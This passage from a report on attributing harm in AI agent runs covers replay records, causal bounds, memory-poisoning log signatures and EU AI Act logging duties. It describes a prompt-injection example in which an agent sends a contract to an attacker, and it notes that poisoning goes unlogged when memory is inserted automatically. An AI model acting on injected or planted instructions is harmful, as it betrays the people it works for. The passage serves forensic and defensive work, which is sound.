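The difference between the two methods grows with the number of possible tokens. In Mahale's tests on pairs of artificial distributions with a distance of 0.18, maximal coupling gave 82% agreement in every case. Sharing a random number gave 63% agreement in one case with 32 tokens, but only 0.4% in another with 100,000. With so many tokens, each one occupies a tiny part of the range, and a small change in the probabilities of the tokens listed before it can move it to a different part. Mahale has not tested either method on a language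 model.

Even under maximal coupling, two long texts are likely to diverge. If the distance is 0.01 at every token, the chance that 100 tokens in a row agree is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. After the first disagreement, the contexts differ more, so the distance usually grows.

Mahale also recommends computing each random number from the run, the step and the repetition, instead of taking the next number in a stream. The draw at step 7 then doesn't depend on how many draws came before it. This would have prevented the mismatch in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's replay test, because there would have been no stream position to lose.

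### Mahale's record specification

Mahale worked out which records the estimates need and sorted them into four levels, each of which includes the ones below it. Level L0 is what the EU's AI Act will require once its logging rules apply. At L1, someone can reconstruct the order and content of a run. At L2, someone can replay a step under a changed action with the original randomness. At L3, the record can withstand a dispute.

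| Record | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **L1** | | |
| R1. Run identifier, step order and the source of each step's input | Holding earlier steps fixed, which every estimate needs | Metadata |
| R2. Type of each step | Choosing an intervention that is valid for that step | Metadata |
| R3. Inputs and outputs of every step | Substituting a different output and comparing it with the original | Storage grows with use |
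| R4. A fixed outcome rule that calls no model | Measuring an effect without adding a judge's own variation | Metadata |
| **L2** | | |
| R5. Random draws computed from run, step and repetition | Total effects with common random numbers, and mediated effects | Nothing if designed in, impossible to add later |
| R6. The probabilities behind each draw | Maximal coupling, which narrows the range for mediated effects | The most expensive item |
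| R7. Model, software and hardware versions | Separating an effect from replay noise | Metadata |
| R8. Whether each tool has side effects | Replaying a run without repeating the harm | Metadata |
| R9. The outside data each tool read, and when | Comparing two runs in the same surroundings | Storage grows with use |
| **L3** | | |
| R10. Logs kept as long as the documentation | Making any of these estimates years later | A change of policy |
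| R11. One party responsible for the whole run, or a shared identifier | Reassembling a run that several companies' services handled | Cooperation between companies |
| R12. The sign of each effect, and the rate of undefined cases | Noticing opposing effects behind a mediated share | Metadata |

In the contract case, R8 would mark the sending tool as unsafe to repeat, so the replay software would block any call to it and log the attempt. R4 is easy to satisfy because a simple rule can check whether the recipient's address is Alice's. Many agent experiments instead use a language model to judge the outcome, and the judge's inconsistency adds noise to every estimate.

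R5 distinguishes an irrelevant step from a decisive one in Mahale's four-step chain. It also helps an investigator interpret a score of zero, because the recorded draws show whether the step had no effect or its direct and mediated effects cancelled out.

If a record lacks R5 and R6, an investigator can still measure average effects with fresh draws, because these need the earlier steps but not the original randomness. The investigator can also measure a direct effect with all later actions pinned, since the software doesn't redraw those actions. But the investigator can't measure the total effect with common random numbers, or the mediated effect, which depends on it. If the application did not store the probabilities for R6, someone with the same model and software can recompute them by running the model on the original context.

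The specification describes steps, but one model call may read dozens of context items, so attribution after a prompt injection needs further records. The investigator has to know where each item begins and ends in the prompt, who supplied it, and which version of the agent's memory it came from. To check authorization, the investigator also needs the permission rules that were in force at the time.

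No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and the costs Mahale gives are reasoned estimates. Keeping logs for ten years could also conflict with EU law's limits on storing personal data, a question Mahale leaves open.

### Bounds when nobody can re-run the agent

Sometimes a replay is impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model or the application did not save its state. Records of many runs can still bound the probability that a given event was necessary for the harm. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) derives the narrowest such bounds for a run in which every variable is known.

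Their worked example fits the contract case if the email can affect the call only through the plan. Suppose the plan was bad, meaning it named the attacker's address, in 60% of past runs with the injected email and 30% of those without it. Suppose also that the contract went to the attacker in 80% of the runs with a bad plan and 20% of those with a good one.

In the run under investigation, the email was present, the plan was bad and the contract went to the attacker. Would the contract have gone to Alice without the email?

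Let $u$ be the probability that the plan would have named the attacker even without the email. Out of 100 runs with the email, 60 have a bad plan. At most 30 of those 60 can be runs that would have had a bad plan anyway, because that is how many bad plans occur without the email. So $u$ lies between 0 and 0.5. Let $r$ be the probability that the call would have been harmful with a good plan. By the same reasoning, $r$ is at most $0.2/0.8=0.25$. The probability of harm without the email is

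$$u+(1-u)\,r,$$

which is at most $0.5+0.5\times0.25=0.625$ and can be as low as zero. The probability that removing the email would have prevented the harm is therefore between 37.5% and 100%.

In this example, the email raises the rate of harm only from 38% to 56% on average. The answer for this particular run differs because the record shows that the plan was bad and the call followed it. Data on the email and the outcome alone would give a lower limit of 32%. Knowing the plan narrows the range, but it remains wide.

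The range shrinks to its lower limit, 37.5%, if we also assume that there is no run in which the email would have prevented a bad plan, and none in which a bad plan would have prevented the harmful call. The method can also bound the direct and indirect effects, though their limits don't generally add up to the limits for the total effect.

Zhou and Sun assume that the random influences on each variable are independent, and they show why the record must be complete. Suppose one fair coin determines the plan and another determines the call, and the contract goes to the attacker only when the coins match. Someone who sees only the harmful outcome knows that the coins matched, so the coins are no longer independent given that outcome. Recording the plan too reveals both coins, which restores independence. For an agent, the assumption could fail if something unrecorded, such as an unlogged memory,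 influenced both the plan and the call.

To estimate the probabilities, an investigator also needs comparable past runs with and without the injection, in which nothing unrecorded influenced both whether the injection was present and how the agent behaved. A new attack that happened once may have no such runs, and the investigator could then get them only by re-running the agent.

### Signatures of memory poisoning in logs

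Logs can provide stronger evidence when an attack had to leave a particular trace. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies memory-poisoning attacks that make an agent send data out. If the agent can get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, the log must show a memory retrieval before the outgoing message. This order held in all 289 successful attacks across 87 scenario configurations.

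If the contract agent can read memory only through a logged tool, and the log has no retrieval before the call, the memory note could not have supplied the attacker's address in that session.

Many applications insert stored notes into the context automatically instead of having the agent fetch them, so there is no tool call to leave a trace. In one of Leong's comparisons, all 80 successful attacks left this trace when the agent fetched the memory itself, but none of the 141 successful attacks did when the surrounding software supplied the text. An application can fix this by logging each automatic retrieval as its own event, which current monitoring standards support.

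The presence of a retrieval is much weaker evidence. Agents often look something up in memory before sending a legitimate message, and they did so in between 25% and 58% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms based on this pattern would be correct. Leong also checked whether the recipient was outside the organisation, but that rule flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in the test. Combining the two checks still flagged 45% of them.

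Leong concludes that the pattern is a precondition for the attack and doesn't show malice. The pattern doesn't show causation either, because a log in which the contract agent retrieved the note and then sent the contract shows only that the note reached the model.

The 289 cases also provide less certainty than 289 independent cases would, because many share the same scenario. No single planned experiment was large enough to show that exceptions occur less than 10% of the time. The stronger support for the rule is that the agent needs the planted text to learn the attacker's address, but this fails if the agent can guess the address or find it elsewhere. In one experiment, 7 of 40 successful attacks sent the message to an attacker's address other than the one planted for that scenario.

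### What the EU AI Act requires

The record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An office assistant that emails contracts probably falls under neither annex, in which case the duties below do not apply to it.

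Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed many of these duties. According to its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the reason was delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The regulation changes the dates but not the wording of the articles in the table. Mahale describes what those articles contain.

| Article | Duty | Date of application |
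|---|---|---|
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 18 | Providers keep technical documentation for ten years | Same |
| 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same |
| 21(2) | Providers give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request | Same |
| 73(6) | Providers investigate serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
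| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

A provider is the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

None of these articles requires a provider to record which documents, messages or memory notes were in a model's context, or how much each one influenced the output. The European Commission's *Article 12* page requires only that systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". *Article 12* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, which gives the full text, says the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and the deployer's own monitoring. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to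 a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, including credit scoring, the provider decides how detailed the logs are.

The general description of a system is kept for ten years, but a log of what it did on a particular day may be kept for only six months. If an attacker plants a memory note and waits longer than that, the log of the session in which it was planted may no longer exist. Each company also keeps only the logs under its control, so nobody has to hold the complete record of a run that several services handled.

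Article 73(6) comes closest to requiring causal attribution. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate it, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. If the Act covered the contract agent, deleting the note from its live memory without saving a copy might be such an alteration. The article doesn't specify what records the investigation should use.

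Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale concludes that the deployer doesn't have to explain how the system produced its output, so an affected person couldn't use Article 86 to demand an attribution score.

Mahale argues that people have had the right to an explanation since August 2026, although nobody yet has to keep the records that could support one. Judging by the amended text on EUR-Lex, the right may have little practical effect for now. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The rules that classify systems as high-risk have also been postponed. On a literal reading, a credit-scoring agent launched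 in 2026 could remain outside Articles 73 and 86, and never have to meet the logging rules, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The Act's prohibitions apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The 2026 regulation lets it order these providers to explain their systems and to retain any data needed to assess compliance. But an order to retain data can't recover a prompt that the application never saved.

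More detailed requirements could still come from technical standards. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies for logging specifications that cover everything in Article 12, but it did not specify any log content itself. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until 20 August 2026, but Mahale could not read it because drafts at that stage are not public. The Commission must also publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. Mahale proposes that these plans cover the records needed for replay, including random draws and software versions.
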